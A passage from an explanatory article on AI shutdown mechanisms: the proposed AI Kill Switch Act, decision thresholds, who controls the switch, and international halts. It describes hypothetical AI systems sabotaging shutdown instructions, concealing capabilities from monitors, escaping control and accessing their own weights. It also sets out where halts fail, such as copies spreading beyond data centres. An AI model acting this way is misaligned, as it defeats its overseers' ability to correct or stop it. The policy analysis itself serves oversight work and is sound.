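3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
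4. The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second trigger requires a minimum amount of harm. The fourth could cover an AI assistant that deletes one customer's files while pursuing a mistaken goal, although the action ordered would have to be proportionate to the incident. The emergency power is also narrow because it applies only after an incident. The Secretary could not use it just because several experts predicted that a model would soon become dangerous.

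The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither official would have to agree, so one department would make the decision. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, and report the order to Congress.

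A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Delay would therefore prolong the halt. If orders were suspended during appeals, a company could keep a dangerous model running by filing an appeal.

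Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. $20 million is about 15 days of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year from its AI system, and about three and a half hours for one earning $50 billion. The largest companies might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to stop, but the Attorney General could also take them to court.

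In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still listed the bill among proposals, alongside other bills in Congress. The explainer also mentioned an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch and accelerate independent oversight.

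### One decider or several

The case for a single decision-maker is speed. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* argues that the power to shut down AI is useless in an emergency if too many people must agree, but that if too few people hold it, they may use it as a political or commercial weapon.

This trade-off is less severe when any few members of a large group can act. Suppose each of the laboratory's 15 members has a 50% chance of recognizing a real emergency and signing a stop order within an hour, and a 2% chance of wrongly signing an order against any given harmless run, perhaps for political reasons. If the members act independently, the results are as follows.

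| Who must sign | Real emergency halted within an hour | Harmless run halted |
|---|---|---|
| One named member | 50% | 2% |
| Any 1 of 15 | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| Any 4 of 15 | 98% | 0.02% |
| Any 8 of 15 | 50% | Almost never |

On these assumptions, letting any 4 members order a halt is both faster and safer than relying on one named member. A government could narrow the gap by keeping a trained official on duty day and night. Allies might also sign together, which would make wrongful halts much more common than in the table. But the calculation shows that sharing the power to stop need not make it slow if the threshold is low.

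A vague trigger weakens either arrangement. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly precise about who may order one, but its broad definition of lost control leaves the Secretary much of the decision about when one is justified. Requiring four signatures would not solve this if four governments could treat any minor malfunction as a pretext for a shutdown.

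Other critics worry about attackers. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that mandatory shutdown controls could create new weaknesses throughout digital infrastructure. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. The article recommends mandatory security testing and clear liability rules instead. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also opposes the Act on security grounds.

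The comparison with the Clipper chip is imperfect, because the Act would have the government send its order to the company, which would operate the controls itself. The Act does not require a direct government connection to the machines. But the critics are right that a central shutdown system is an attractive target. Anyone who disabled Control Room would halt all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. The same attack on a system that served hospitals would do far more damage, so companies may have to accept a less reliable halt there in return for fewer accidental halts.

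### Finding who controls the switch

A stop order works only if its recipient can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an AI system can be shut down at many levels, from the electricity and chips to the software and network connections. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over that shutdown. This organisation may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Whoever issues an order must therefore find out where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact the intervention owner.

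The right recipient of a stop order depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the account or a network operator can block the criminal's internet address. If an AI agent has escaped from its test environment without the developer's knowledge, the developer may have no way to shut it down. Stopping it could require several organisations to combine broader measures.

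Some tools cut off an agent's access to other systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its task. An operator can use it on a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. This resembles withholding a key, since the agent can no longer open anything protected by those credentials. But the underlying model may still be running, and the agent can still use any access that doesn't require the blocked credentials.

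The AND-and-OR method for finding blocking coalitions also shows which owners must obey. Suppose copies of a model run in two data centres. At each one, either the electricity supplier (P) or the operator (O) can stop the machines. The model stops everywhere when

(P1 OR O1) AND (P2 OR O2),

where each letter means that the organisation carries out the order. Swapping AND and OR gives the condition for at least one copy to continue:

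(P1 AND O1) OR (P2 AND O2),

where each letter now means that the organisation fails to carry it out. One cooperative organisation per site is enough for a halt, but every site needs one. With ten sites and a single organisation at each that obeys 95% of the time, the chance of a complete halt is only 60%. Adding a second, independent organisation at each site raises it to about 97.5%.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a gap. Its emergency orders go to the company that operates and sells the AI system. The first trigger for an order is that the system has sabotaged an instruction to shut down, in which case the company may already have tried and failed to stop it. The next order would need to go to a data-centre landlord or an electricity supplier, but the Act's definition does not cover them unless they also operate and sell the system.

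### When the machines are abroad

An international halt requires even more information. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what governments would need. They would first have to locate AI chips, because nobody can inspect or switch off chips they cannot find. Governments could ask manufacturers and distributors for shipping records, concentrate the chips in registered data centres and send inspectors to count them. They would also need to monitor how the chips were used, protect model weights from theft and perhaps restrict research into more efficient algorithms, since better algorithms let a hidden project achieve more with fewer chips.

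Barnett and colleagues rated how ready each method was in 2025. Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing controls there received the highest rating, meaning no technological obstacle remained. Chips that report their location or enforce rules themselves received the lowest, meaning they had no working prototypes. Governments could therefore begin with tracking, inspections and data-centre controls while engineers develop chips that check licences. The ratings are preliminary and concern only technology, so a high rating for inspections does not mean that a state would admit the inspectors.

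Under one of their plans, governments would stop the production of advanced AI chips rather than control existing machines. These chips are made in a few dozen large, fragile factories. Rival states could verify the halt independently, for example by using satellites and monitoring electricity use. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so the plan would slow future development without stopping a model that is already dangerous.

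Barnett and colleagues treat emergencies separately. If an AI system is confined to data centres, shutting it down is relatively straightforward once the authorities know which ones. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically possible. They suggest further research into last resorts, including cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Such measures would also harm people who had nothing to do with the AI system, which is a strong reason to prevent copies from spreading.

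Even if a data centre's location is known, a foreign government may refuse to pass on the order. OpenAI's staff work for the company that wanted the pauses, and Anthropic was subject to the law behind the June order. Neither case involved a state that distrusted whoever gave the order and wanted to keep its model running. In that situation, Plan A would rely on the threat of a mutual shutdown, which no government has tried.

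A stop order at the 15-member laboratory would probably work quickly as long as the host country accepted the treaty. In a dispute, the host could block the order, keep the machines running and report that they had stopped. The other members could discover this only if they already had inspectors or reliable monitoring equipment inside the data centre, and they would still need a way to make the host comply.
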